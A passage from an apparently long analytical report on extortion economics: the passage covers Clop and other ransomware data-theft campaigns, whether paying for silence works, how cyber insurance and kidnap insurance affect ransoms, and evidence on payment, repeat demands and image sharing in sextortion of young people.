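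Some of the later decline in payments was due to the stolen data rather than to a change in the victims. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Clop had taken, so they didn't need to negotiate to find out. The Cleo files were not very sensitive. The stolen Windchill data was mostly engineering files and product specifications, and GuidePoint attributed the lack of payments to regulators putting less pressure on firms over such material than over customers' personal data.

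The Oracle attacks are the best comparison with the Accellion attacks. Most of the Oracle victims couldn't reconstruct what Clop had stolen, and the data was often commercially sensitive, as in 2021. Yet few replied to the group. By then companies had learned that paying doesn't remove the duty to notify regulators and customers, and does little to prevent lawsuits. The difference is hard to explain without a change in victims' attitudes. Still, the victims were different organisations, and Coveware saw only some of them.

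Refusal did not stop Clop, which kept attacking after its Cleo and Oracle campaigns. It used the same method and changed only the software it attacked, so there is no clear displacement either. The low cost of each attempt probably explains this. According to Coveware, the Accellion flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. GuidePoint estimates that victims who pay ShinyHunters, another data-theft group, pay about $600,000 on average in 2026. If a flaw costs $300,000 and a payer brings in $600,000, one payment covers two campaigns. With 300 victims per campaign, the break-even payment rate is under 0.2%, and a group with money left over from MOVEit can afford several losing campaigns while it waits for a victim that will pay to keep its data private.

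### What a payment for silence buys

Coveware found that victims paid in 15% of cases involving only data theft in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, down from 25% in late 2025. Three recent episodes help explain why so few victims pay for a promise they can't check.

In February 2024, police from several countries raided LockBit, then a leading ransomware group, in Operation Cronos. They found data that LockBit had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* acknowledges that many advisers had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. Economic models of ransomware also assume that profit-seeking gangs have this incentive.

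In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole customers' sales records from Klue, a company that gathers market intelligence. Klue told customers that Icarus was taking steps to delete the data, and somebody reportedly paid a ransom. But Icarus had apparently been hacked, and a second criminal group then posted what looked like some of the same data and also demanded money.

The Silent Ransom Group, which steals files without encrypting them, mainly targets law firms. Its internal chats leaked in 2026, exposing several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret.

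LockBit broke its promise to delete paying victims' files, but it may still have kept them secret until the police arrived. Coveware by Veeam accepts that payment may lower the risk of release in the short or medium term. In the Klue and Silent Ransom cases, even a gang that wanted to protect its reputation couldn't have kept the information secret, because outsiders obtained it. The affiliates who carried out an attack and the brokers who sold access to the victim may also have copies of the stolen files, so one group's promise doesn't bind everyone who has them. In September 2026, intruders using the ShinyHunters name reportedly broke into Clop's own leak site and demanded a payment and a public apology.

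According to Proofpoint, 22% of British organisations that pay face further extortion. Thieves can also return to organisations that refuse, so without the rate for that group, it is unclear whether paying makes another demand more likely or just fails to prevent one.

Data-theft extortion is the nearest corporate equivalent of a threat to publish a fake picture, because in both cases the victim pays for silence that nobody can verify. Companies took about four years to stop paying Clop, even with lawyers, negotiators and past cases to consult. Individuals who receive a threat usually have one evening to decide and no adviser to help them.

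### Where the attackers went

If refusal displaced ransomware attacks, the victims or the methods should have changed. There are signs of both, though several have already reversed.

Experts disagree about whether gangs are moving to smaller firms. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers now aim to hit many small and medium-sized companies, assuming they pay faster. The Record attributes the rise in the median payment to gangs focusing on larger victims. In Coveware's cases, the median victim had 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025, 200 in the fourth and 750 by the second quarter of 2026, so any move towards small firms was brief. Verizon's 2025 report found ransomware in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized firms and 39% at large ones. Because these are shares of each group's breaches, they don't show that criminals have begun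 to prefer small firms.

Coveware described the ransomware market as split in two in 2025. Akira, a group that encrypts files, made cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies. It demanded less than the gangs that spent heavily to reach large enterprises, and its victims paid more often than average. Coveware wondered whether rivals would copy Akira. Akira's share of cases fell from 34% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026, and by late 2026 no group had more than 6%.

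Attacks on law firms are the clearest sign that attackers choose victims by what they will pay. Members of the Silent Ransom Group study staff profiles on a firm's website, then telephone partners or helpdesks while posing as IT support. Some have walked into offices, pretending to do maintenance, and copied files from the firm's machines. A few firms paid enough to help raise Coveware's average payment by 176% in one quarter, and Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the 100 largest American law firms. The work takes skill and hours on the telephone, so the campaign fits the prediction that criminals with limited time pick the victims most likely to pay. But the group was already targeting law firms in 2025, and nobody has shown that it moved to them because other companies refused.

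Gangs have also tried bribery. A member of the Medusa ransomware group offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, later 25%, for access to the broadcaster's network through his work computer. Coveware attributes this to shrinking profits, which push gangs towards a few rich targets that are expensive to break into. If so, refusal to pay has raised the cost of an attack. Other gangs have become more aggressive with existing victims. The security firm Arete told Chainalysis that some now contact the victim's employees and customers, and Coveware warns of "swatting", false emergency calls that send armed police to an executive's home.

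Evidence conflicts on whether data theft is replacing encryption. Coveware found encryption in nearly nine out of ten cases in the third quarter of 2025 and in 68% in the fourth. By October 2026 it was describing a decisive shift to stealing data without encrypting files. In the Sophos survey, however, extortion without encryption fell from 6% of attacks in 2025 to 2% in 2026, and the share of attacks that encrypted files rose from 50% to 56%. Sophos asked organisations whether ransomware had hit them, and a firm that lost files to a caller posing as IT support might not have answered yes. Coveware's clients are firms that received a demand and called for help, so its figures include few of the attacks that firms stopped by themselves.

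Coveware predicted in February 2026 that gangs would go back to encryption, since victims pay more often to recover their systems than to keep stolen data secret. In October it said only that some groups might. As of the third quarter, Coveware hadn't seen this shift in its own cases. If it happens, it would hurt hospitals and factories more than the decline in payments for stolen data helped them, because encryption stops their work.

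People working alone or in tiny groups accounted for 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025. Their share rose to 12%, 13% and 17% over the next three quarters, then fell back to 6% in the third quarter of 2026. Because these figures come from one company's caseload, a swing of that size may mean very little.

### Other explanations for the same trends

Better backups are the most common explanation for the fall in payments. Coveware, which now belongs to a backup company, credited them in 2023, along with more spending on security and planning. The Sophos survey only partly supports this. Victims used backups to restore their files in 56% of encryption cases in 2020, 73% in 2022, 54% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. The payment rate among these victims was lowest in 2020, when backup use was near its lowest, and it fell between 2024 and 2025 even though backup use dropped by 14 points.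 Backups also can't explain why fewer companies pay to suppress stolen data. Lawyers' advice and experience of broken promises fit that decline much better.

Police action probably explains some of the fall in revenue. Derrick's *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand* reports that payments in the first half of 2024 were 2.3% higher than a year earlier, but that the first estimate for the whole year was 35% lower. The drop came in the second half, after the LockBit raid and the collapse of another leading group the same year. THE Journal's *As Ransomware Payoffs Decline, Attackers Change Tactics* (2025) describes attack volume as steady in 2024, which suggests that the raids reduced gangs' earnings more than the number of attacks. LockBit relaunched but posted fewer victims each quarter of 2026 and dropped out of Check Point's top ten.

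Check Point Research describes a recurring pattern in which affiliates scatter after a police operation and the surviving groups absorb them. The number of active groups rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, fell to 71 in early 2026, then rose to 117 by the third quarter of 2026. The ten largest groups accounted for 71% of listed victims in the first quarter of 2026 and 49% in the third. This displacement among offenders can lower the payment rate by itself, because victims have less reason to trust an unknown gang. New gangs may also write poor software. One, VolkLocker, had a flaw that let some victims decrypt their files for free.

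New groups also have reasons to exaggerate, and 42 of the 117 groups in Check Point's count had never posted a victim before. One group, DeadLock, published most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently older cases it had not listed before. Arete saw several groups repost old victims or copy names from rivals' sites. Such padding could account for part of the 2026 record, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. Verizon's figures, which don't depend on leak sites, show ransomware in 48% of breaches in the 2026 edition, up from 44%. That suggests a real increase, but one much smaller than 75%, and ransomware's share of breaches can rise even if the number of attacks does not.

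Cheaper access to victims may be another reason that attacks have risen while the payment rate has fallen. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the average price that criminals paid for access to a company's network fell from about $1,427 to $439, according to figures that the security firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. It attributed the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Saving about $1,000 makes little difference to a gang when the median ransom payment is nearly $60,000. The glut of passwords matters more because it lets gangs attack more organisations. Attacks might have risen faster if victims had gone on paying at the 2019 rate, but no published series can show how much faster.

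## Insurance: whether cover raises or restrains payments

Insurers pay for many of the negotiators and recovery firms that victims call after a ransomware attack, and they often reimburse the ransom too, which makes paying cheaper for the victim. But unlike a single victim, an insurer also pays for later attacks on its other customers, so it has a reason to hold ransoms down.

### How a policy changes the choice

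Ransomware cover usually comes as part of a broader cyber insurance policy. The policy can reimburse the ransom, replace income lost while systems are down, and pay for lawyers, investigators, negotiators and data recovery, each up to a limit.

Suppose again that a firm faces a $100,000 ransom and would lose $140,000 by refusing. Paying would restore everything at once, and under any insurance policy the firm would bear the first $10,000 of a loss.

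| What the policy covers | Firm's cost if it pays | Firm's cost if it refuses | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $140,000 | Pay |
| The ransom only | $10,000 | $140,000 | Pay |
| Losses from refusing only | $100,000 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Both | $10,000 | $10,000 | No difference |

Ransom-only cover would also lead a firm to pay if refusing cost it just $60,000, although that firm would refuse if it had no insurance. Under a policy that covers both the ransom and the cost of refusing, the firm has no financial reason to prefer either choice, so the insurer's preference could decide. In the table's example, the insurer would prefer payment because the ransom would cost it $90,000 and refusal would cost it $130,000. If the attacker demanded $200,000, the insurer would prefer refusal.

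### What insured victims paid in the Netherlands

The best evidence on individual victims comes from *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues. It combines attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from an incident-response company, which investigates attacks and helps victims recover. It includes 382 cases in which the victim's insurance status is known.

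| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share who paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average ransom among those who paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |
| Average income to criminals per victim | about €312,000 | about €32,000 |

Insured organisations were a fifth of these victims but accounted for 70% of the ransom money. They may differ from uninsured ones in other ways, so the researchers used a two-step model, which estimates first whether a victim pays and then how much. It controls for the victim's revenue, its backups, whether the attacker stole data, the year, and whether the case came from the police, the company or both.

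With those factors held constant, insured victims who paid gave about 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 5 times. The difference in how often the two groups paid disappeared, but that estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from insurance cutting the odds of payment by two-thirds to nearly doubling them.

The model may also leave out some of insurance's effect on the decision to pay. Among victims who went to the incident-response company, 52% paid, compared with 21% of those known only to the police. Insurers often send their clients to such companies. If insurance leads a victim to hire one, and the company makes payment easier to arrange, the model attributes the payment to the company. But the gap may also arise because victims in the worst trouble are the most likely to hire help, and the data can't separate these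 explanations.

The larger ransoms have more than one possible cause too. Firms with valuable data may be more likely to insure it and more willing to pay to get it back. The researchers suggest that victims spend more freely when an insurer is paying, but note that this should also make more of them pay. Attackers may ask insured victims for more, which could raise the amounts without raising the share who pay. The model leaves out the attacker's demand, so it can't test this.

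The Dutch cases end in 2022, and payment rates have fallen since. Only about a fifth of the GuidePoint clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, although many of the clients have insurance, according to Hinton. The sample is small and doesn't separate insured from uninsured clients, but a rate that low would be unlikely if insured victims routinely paid.

### What insurers tell their clients

In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) found no strong evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay. Their findings come from a year-long project by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, which included interviews and a workshop with insurers, brokers, lawyers, officials and response firms. The project examined critics' claim that insurers push victims to pay because a ransom costs less than weeks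 of lost business.

Almost all the interviewees said that insurers don't advise clients on whether to pay. The best-known counterexample is Lake City, Florida, where a spokesperson said after an attack in 2019 that the insurer had made the decision. But someone directly involved told the researchers that the insurer wasn't in the meetings and that the advice came from an outside lawyer. Many of the interviewees earn their living from cyber insurance, so their accounts call for caution, but even practitioners who blamed insurers for the growth of ransomware agreed that insurers don't give this advice.

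Insurers have more say over reimbursement. Many policies require the insurer's written consent before the victim pays, and insurers told the researchers that they agree only as a last resort. But they rarely refuse unless the payment might break sanctions law. One American broker said, "I've yet to see an insurer say, 'no, we disagree'". Few policies define what a victim must try first, so even a careless insurer can describe its payments as a last resort.

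Insurance does restrain payment in less direct ways. A firm that knows its lost income is covered can take a few days to find out whether its backups work. A director of a recovery firm told the workshop that even a short delay makes victims less likely to pay. Some insurers also follow the negotiations closely and withhold consent until the ransom drops. LockBit complained in its ransom note about "sneaky" insurers who obstruct negotiations and never pay the full amount the policy allows.

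These restraints are weaker when the attacker threatens to publish stolen data. An insurer can estimate the cost of a week's closure more easily than the cost of embarrassment or future lawsuits. Outside lawyers, who often run the response for insurers, may stress the risk of being sued. At least one response firm reportedly takes a percentage of each payment, which would give it no interest in keeping the ransom small.

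### Whether attackers look for insured victims

In a 2021 interview, a member of the REvil ransomware group called insured companies "one of the tastiest morsels". If attackers generally sought out insured firms, buying cover would raise a firm's risk of attack, and the spread of insurance would shift attacks towards insured firms.

MacColl and colleagues think the claim that attackers seek out insured organisations is overstated. Attackers mostly get in by sending deceptive emails widely or scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, and neither method identifies who has insurance. Criminals who sell access to company networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry, revenue and number of devices. The researchers found one advertisement that mentioned insurance.

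Large firms also buy cyber insurance more often than small ones. They face the highest risk of attack, according to the University of Twente's summary of Meurs's doctoral research with the Dutch police. Insured firms could therefore be attacked more often even if no attacker knew about their policies.

Attackers learn about insurance once they are inside a victim's network. The economist Anja Shortland, who studies ransom markets, says in The International Risk Podcast's *Inside the Ransomware Economy* that they often spend two to four days looking through a victim's files before locking them. A leaked 2021 manual from the Conti group told members to search for words such as "policy" and "underwriting". TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports that Meurs, who studied 453 attacks, also found attackers searching for insurance documents, and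 that they demand significantly more when they find a policy. NCC Group, a security company that studied more than 700 negotiations, concluded that a stolen policy severely limits the victim's options.

This probably partly explains why insured victims in the Dutch data paid more. The effect may be strongest for small firms, whose policy limits are often far higher than their cash reserves. MacColl and colleagues add that nobody knows how often attackers find a victim's policy, and that the victim's revenue still seems to matter most in setting the demand.

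AI could make it routine for attackers to search stolen files for a victim's policy limit, because software can read thousands of files easily. It also lets attackers reach more small organisations. Hinton describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into print-management servers at 395 organisations, at least 11 of them within 26 seconds. GuidePoint has told insurers to revisit risk models that assume attackers have limited time.

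### How kidnap insurers hold ransoms down

Kidnap insurers have had much longer than cyber insurers to learn how to pay criminals without attracting more of them. Shortland's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016) explains that about 20 competing firms at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, write or reinsure all kidnap cover. When kidnappers seize an insured person, the insurer sends an experienced adviser, who checks that the hostage is alive, guides the bargaining and arranges delivery of the money. About 98% of insured people taken by criminals come home safely.

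The adviser's other job is to keep the ransom low. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, says the final payment should leave the kidnappers with no profit after the cost of holding the hostage. Advisers tell families not to raise their offer in response to threats of violence, because a higher offer would encourage more threats. Insurers also hide the policy from the employees it covers, so a hostage can't reveal it. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably released hostages within a week for around $10,000.

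An insurer has no incentive to bargain hard over a ransom when the benefit goes to strangers, so Lloyd's enforces rules on payment. It can exclude a firm that overpays and leaves others to deal with bolder kidnappers. Individual victims find it hard to refuse payment for the same reason, but the insurers at Lloyd's will face the next kidnapping as a group and can discipline their members.

Whether the system deters kidnappers is less certain. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (Shortland, 2017) argues that excess profits for kidnappers create kidnapping booms and undermine the insurance market. Its main evidence comes from cases where ransom discipline failed. In Somalia, a few very large ransoms led to a surge in piracy that ended only after a costly military intervention, and families who settle generously often become targets again. The argument is good, but it doesn't include a comparison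 of kidnapping rates with and without insurance.

Insurers' first priority is to prevent kidnappings. Their security consultants direct clients to particular hotels, guards and taxi companies, which often have an arrangement with whoever controls the area. That person then earns more by protecting foreigners than by seizing them. The client is safer, but part of the money that would have gone on ransoms now goes on disguised protection payments. Kidnappers can still take travellers who have no such arrangement, so some of this prevention shifts kidnappings to other people.

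In the break-even formula, refusal lowers the share of victims who pay, while kidnap insurers lower the average payment. Insurers can do this because holding a hostage is costly and bargaining makes it take longer. An extorter whose software handles the conversation loses almost nothing by waiting. If each threat costs 40 cents and 1% of targets pay, the extorter breaks even on payments of $40, so a negotiator who bargained an $800 demand down to $400 would still leave the extorter a large profit.

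### Why ransomware insurers found this harder

In a ransomware attack, delay hurts the victim more than the criminal. A power and water utility in Lansing, Michigan, paid a $25,000 ransom in 2016, but the attack cost it $2.4 million in total. Taking another week to halve the ransom would have made no commercial sense. Shortland told King's College London that insurers paid the small early ransoms without question to keep businesses running. Each payment made sense for the client, but criminals learned from them that ransomware was profitable, and the demands grew.

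Ransomware cover also developed in a different part of the industry from kidnap cover, which made the kidnap model harder to copy. American cyber insurance grew mainly out of cover for lawsuits over stolen personal data, so insurers built networks of lawyers and recovery firms to limit legal claims and get clients working again. Lawyers kept the details confidential, which made it harder for insurers to learn from one another's cases. Kidnap insurers at Lloyd's did sell cyber extortion cover, and their negotiators bargained hard, but customers preferred faster settlements. This business had largely ended by about 2019.

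Shortland says in the podcast that cyber insurers never met to agree on a common approach to ransoms, and that each concentrated on its own losses. When a cyber insurer overpays, most of the harm falls on its rivals' customers, whereas a Lloyd's firm that overpays for a hostage may lose its place in the market. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* brought together 25 specialists from both fields, who agreed that the kidnap rules couldn't serve as a model for ransomware.

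### Limits on reimbursing ransoms

Insurers began to restrict cover when they lost money on it. The broker Aon recorded a 323% rise in its clients' ransomware claims between early 2019 and late 2021, and many of the largest American insurers lost money on cyber policies in 2020 and 2021. Insurers raised prices, lowered limits for ransomware and tightened security requirements. In May 2021, AXA said it would stop writing policies in France that reimbursed ransoms.

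*Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) found that insurers' stricter terms raised security standards among buyers but left some organisations unable to get useful cover. The effect on ransoms is harder to identify. Dutch victims who paid in 2022 paid less than those who paid in 2020 and 2021, after allowing for their other characteristics. Meurs and colleagues mention tighter policies as one possible reason, along with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Insurers' rules also apply to only a minority of victims. In a 2023 government survey, 30% of British businesses had some form of cyber cover and 7% had a dedicated policy.

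In 2020 the Dutch justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, asked insurers to stop reimbursing ransoms and instead cover the losses victims suffer by not paying (NL Times, *Insurance providers urged not to pay ransom in cyberattacks*, 2020). Maastricht University had recently paid a ransom of almost €200,000 to recover its systems. His proposal is the "losses from refusing only" policy in the first table, which gives the victim the strongest reason to refuse. But it would cost insurers more whenever the ransom is smaller than those losses, so competing insurers have little reason to offer it voluntarily.

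Dutch insurers may still cover ransoms. The government told parliament in April 2026 that it strongly advised victims not to pay but had no plans for a ban for now. Clyde & Co's *Payment of ransom under a cyber insurance policy* (2026) explains that Dutch courts can void a contract that offends public morals. The law firm thinks ransom cover is probably safe for now, but could become vulnerable if official disapproval becomes a social consensus. It suggests that insurers present payment as a last resort, with strict conditions and limits.

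A ban on reimbursing ransoms might also have less effect than its supporters expect. Meurs and colleagues note that if an insurer still covers the firm's other losses, the firm can use its own money for the ransom. The government could forbid insurers to pay anything to a victim who pays the ransom, but some firms would then go bankrupt because they could afford neither the ransom nor the recovery. The researchers prefer narrower changes, including sharing insurers' data with the police.

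Under a French law passed in January 2023, an insurer may compensate a business for a cyberattack only if the business files a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of learning about the attack. A firm that pays a ransom and reports the attack can still be reimbursed, so the law mainly discourages secrecy. MacColl and colleagues recommended that British insurers require victims to notify the authorities before paying, which would give officials a chance to offer a decryption key or other help while the victim could still refuse to pay.

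### Cover for private individuals

Some household cyber insurance policies cover extortion. Whether they cover a threat to publish a fake sexual picture depends on how they define extortion. If the definition includes only locked devices or stolen data, the policy won't cover a picture that software made from a public photograph, because the extorter hasn't locked or stolen anything. It may not cover real pictures that the victim sent voluntarily either.

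Even with a broader definition, a policy might not reimburse much of the payment. Business policies often require the insurer's consent before a victim pays, and a household policy with the same rule would not reimburse someone who panicked and paid without it. If the policy had a $500 deductible, it would return only $300 of an $800 payment.

Reimbursing ransoms would also be unwise. Suppose 1% of 100,000 people who receive an $800 demand pay it. The extorter collects $800,000. If widespread cover persuaded another 1% of recipients to pay, the extorter's income would double, even if the extorter did not know who had insurance. A household policy could instead exclude the ransom and pay for an adviser to talk to the victim on the evening the demand arrives and for help in getting the pictures taken down. This would give a frightened person some of the time and expertise that help insured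 companies to refuse.

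## Sextortion victims: what follows payment and what follows refusal

People who receive a sextortion threat rarely have an adviser, and many of them are children. In an Australian survey, 46% of young victims said the threat came less than a day after the extorter first contacted them. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), a report by Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, describes extorters setting countdowns or threatening to publish at once if the victim stops replying. These tactics make it hard for the victim to ask a parent for help. Many extorters also send the victim screenshots of his own contact list, which the senders of mass emailed bluffs can't do.

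### Who pays, and how much

*Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,953 people aged 16 to 18. Of these, 220 had faced a threat to share an intimate image of them, and one in five of those victims did what the extorter wanted. About 111 victims were asked for money, a gift card or something else of financial value, and 20 of them (about 18%) sent something. Victims complied more often when the demand was for additional intimate images. About 96 received such a demand, and 34 of them (roughly 35%) sent images.

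Thirteen of the 20 payers sent A$50 or less, and the average payment was probably a little over A$60, so each financial demand earned about A$11. That is little money for an hour of typing in Australia, but it is worth more in Nigeria or Ivory Coast, which had links to 47% of the American reports that Thorn studied. Adults probably pay more. *Online sextortion* (Edwards and Hollely, 2023) analysed 23,705 anonymous reports to Scam Survivors, an online support forum, and found a median demand of $700, but the forum never asked victims whether they had paid.

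Other sources suggest higher payment rates, but they over-represent victims who paid. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data*, which sorts convicted sextortionists into types, found high payment rates in cases where the offender wanted money from adults. An extorter who has collected money leaves more evidence and is probably more likely to end up in court. *To pay or not to pay* (Cross, Holt and Holt, 2025) compared the circumstances of romance-fraud victims who paid after a sextortion threat, but it examines who pays, not what payment achieves.

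### After payment

Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American hotline for child sexual exploitation, searched more than 15 million hotline reports from 2020 to 2023 for cases of sextortion. Only 9% of those cases included details of the effect on the victim. Among the cases that did, 38% mentioned a payment, and 27% of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands.

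The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion* gives a much higher figure. Its analysts read more than 6,500 first-hand accounts on a Reddit forum for victims and found that extorters asked for more money in 93% of the cases where the victim had paid.

The American figure is probably too low. Of 1,000 sextortion reports to the hotline, about 90 describe the effect on the victim. Of those, 34 mention a payment, and nine of the 34 mention a further demand. The other 25 victims who paid may also have faced further demands that nobody wrote down. Technology companies file 85% of the reports, and in late 2022 Facebook and Instagram typically filed theirs within days, so a demand that came later or on another app could easily be missing.

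The Canadian figure is probably too high, because a victim whose extorter took the money and disappeared has little reason to post on a support forum. Suppose 1,000 victims pay and extorters ask 600 of them for more. If half of those 600 post on the forum, but only 6% of the other 400 do, 93% of the victims who post will have faced further demands. If hotline reports include 45% of the further demands, the rate in those reports will be 27%. A true rate of 60% could therefore produce both figures, but so could other rates.

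Even 27% would be a poor result for someone who paid to end the matter. Paying shows the extorter that the victim is willing to pay, and asking again takes only one message. *Sextortion*, a review of the research, also found that complying often led to more threats, whether victims had sent money or further images.

As with companies, there is no comparable rate of repeat demands for people who refuse. Even if that rate is lower, the reason may be that they cut off contact, not that they withheld money. Victims who pay have to keep talking to the extorter to arrange the payment, while those who refuse can block the account and never see the next message.

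### After refusal

Victims most need to know how often extorters share the images of people who refuse to pay, compared with people who pay. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The surveys and helplines combine victims who paid with those who refused, and the share whose images were spread ranges from 1% to about 30%.

How often offenders carry out their threats depends largely on who they are. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, of whom 285 had experienced sextortion as minors. Among those who knew the offender offline, 33% were aware that the offender had carried out a threat, compared with 8% of those who knew the offender only online. A former boyfriend may want revenge and can reach everyone at the victim's school, while a stranger who wants money gains nothing from publishing once the victim has refused.

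Wolak and Finkelhor's *Sextortion*, an earlier American survey of 1,631 victims aged 18 to 25, found that offenders had spread images in about 30% of cases. But 83% of the respondents were women, and many of the offenders were former partners, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to a teenage boy when someone abroad demands money from him.

Ward wrote in *RPH report 2021* that Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports adults, found content online in only 1% of sextortion cases. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre, 22% of 127 of the helpline's clients confirmed that the extorter had shared their images, and another 54% didn't know. Both figures can be true because helpline staff can find a public post, but not a picture sent privately to a victim's sister. ITV News' *New figures show alarming rise in sextortion victims as students often targeted* (2024) describes a caller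 whose extorters put his friends and family into a group chat and posted the images there. Thorn also found that leaked images usually went to friends and family rather than to the public.

| Data | Victims | Share whose images the offender shared |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn and NCMEC, hotline reports | Minors, in 1,837 reports that named a platform for the threatened leak | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 survey | Young people who knew the offender only online | 6%, including personal details |
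| Thorn, 2025 survey | Young people who knew the offender offline | 24%, including personal details |
| Wolak and Finkelhor | Aged 18 to 25, mostly women | About 30% |
| Ward | British adults who contacted a helpline | 1%, counting only content found online |
| UK Safer Internet Centre | 127 clients of the same helpline | 22%, with 54% unsure |

These rates limit how much a payment can achieve. Suppose 18% of victims pay, as in the Australian survey, and strangers share the images of 6% of all victims. If paying gave complete protection, all the sharing would happen to the 82% who refused, about 7% of whom would have their images shared. If 38% paid, that risk would be about 10%. Paying a stranger would therefore reduce the risk by at most about ten percentage points, and the victim might pay hundreds of dollars and would have a good chance of receiving another demand.

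The 6% in Thorn's survey is only about 11 people, and it leaves out sharing victims never discovered. If the true rate were 22%, as among the British helpline's clients, the same calculation would put the risk for people who refuse at 27% to 35%. Paying would then be worth considering if it worked. The frequency of further demands suggests that it often doesn't, but the helpline's clients may have had worse experiences than most victims.

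Ransomware gangs have some reason to carry out their threats, because future victims will read about it. An extorter who uses a false profile and a script has no reputation to maintain, so sharing the images of someone who has blocked the account is mostly wasted effort. That might change if software could message a victim's whole contact list without human effort. The current low rates of sharing come from a period when a person usually had to do that work, and they may not hold for AI-scaled extortion.

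### Figures from companies that sell help

Digital Forensics Corp charges victims for help, and its *Sextortion Report 2025* (2025) states that people under 40 make up 59.32% of the company's cases. Older people can more easily afford a private firm, so they probably make up a larger share of its cases than of a free service's. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report* states that 64% of victims in the British helpline sample were between 18 and 34.

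Such companies also have a financial interest in convincing victims that refusing is dangerous without professional help. On the Reddit forum, victims compared some firms' high-pressure sales tactics to those of the extorters. Some who had paid thousands of dollars advised others not to hire these firms. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that firms overpromised, for example by claiming that they could stop an extorter from sharing images. Based on the victims' accounts, the Centre favours refusing to pay and cutting off all contact, which costs nothing.

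### Whether the advice has reduced attempts

For years, charities and police have told victims not to pay, yet reports of sextortion have kept rising. Report Remove, a British service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves so that the IWF can have them blocked or taken down. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* counts 1,894 reports in 2025, 66% more than in 2024. Analysts confirmed criminal images in 1,175 of them, and 394 of those involved sextortion. According to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), sextortion's share of confirmed reports rose from 23% to 34% in a year. Sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the total for 2025.

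Publicity probably explains some of this growth, since the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) promoted Report Remove through police forces and schools. The IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* presents a 77% rise in young people's reports as a success for its awareness campaign. A rise in reports can therefore be evidence of both a growing threat and a successful campaign. Analysts also count a report as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the image shows it, so the total can rise because more children explain what happened.

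Advice not to pay usually comes with advice to report. A successful campaign could therefore increase reports to Report Remove, because victims who would have paid in silence would instead refuse and report. Refusals similarly lengthen the lists on ransomware leak sites.

American hotline figures depend heavily on reporting by technology companies. Reports rose sharply from mid-2022, when NCMEC warned the companies about financial sextortion. Thorn attributes a dip in the first half of 2023 to slower reporting by Facebook and Instagram. On the Scam Survivors forum, reports fell from more than 400 a month in 2016 to about 20 a month in early 2023. Edwards and Hollely think victims may have found other places to report, so the fall may not mean that the advice reduced the crime.

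Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who never reported anything. In the Australian survey, 142 of 1,953 adolescents (7.3%) had faced sextortion by someone they knew only online. In an American survey of 12- to 17-year-olds, published in 2020 and cited by Wolbers and colleagues, about 5% had experienced sextortion, and 27% of those victims knew the offender only online, which is about 1.4% of everyone surveyed. The Australians were older and lived in a different country, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain without a real increase in threats from strangers. Two in five of the Australian victims said the images had been digitally manipulated, which suggests that some offenders didn't need a real picture.

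The advice has therefore not stopped sextortion from growing. It may have slowed the growth, but no published figures show how many attempts there would have been without it. The effect could be small, given the Australian payment rate. If extorters keep going when four in five young people already send no money, payments from the remaining fifth must be enough to cover their costs.

A better test would repeat the same survey every year. About 3% of the Australian adolescents had faced a threat in the previous 12 months, and researchers could track that figure alongside the share of victims who paid. They could also run a campaign in only some schools. Comparing the schools would show whether the advice changes how victims respond, but probably not whether it deters extorters, because an extorter abroad can't tell which schools took part and any fall in attempts would be spread over all of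 them.

### Suicide and advice that stops at refusal

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) cites a joint warning from February 2023, in which the FBI and agencies in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand said a financial sextortion crisis had led to more than a dozen suicides. In Thorn's hotline data, one in six of the reports that described the effect on the victim mentioned thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 15% of victims said they had harmed themselves in response to the extortion. Some may have been obeying the offender, because nearly one in ten victims had received a demand to hurt themselves.

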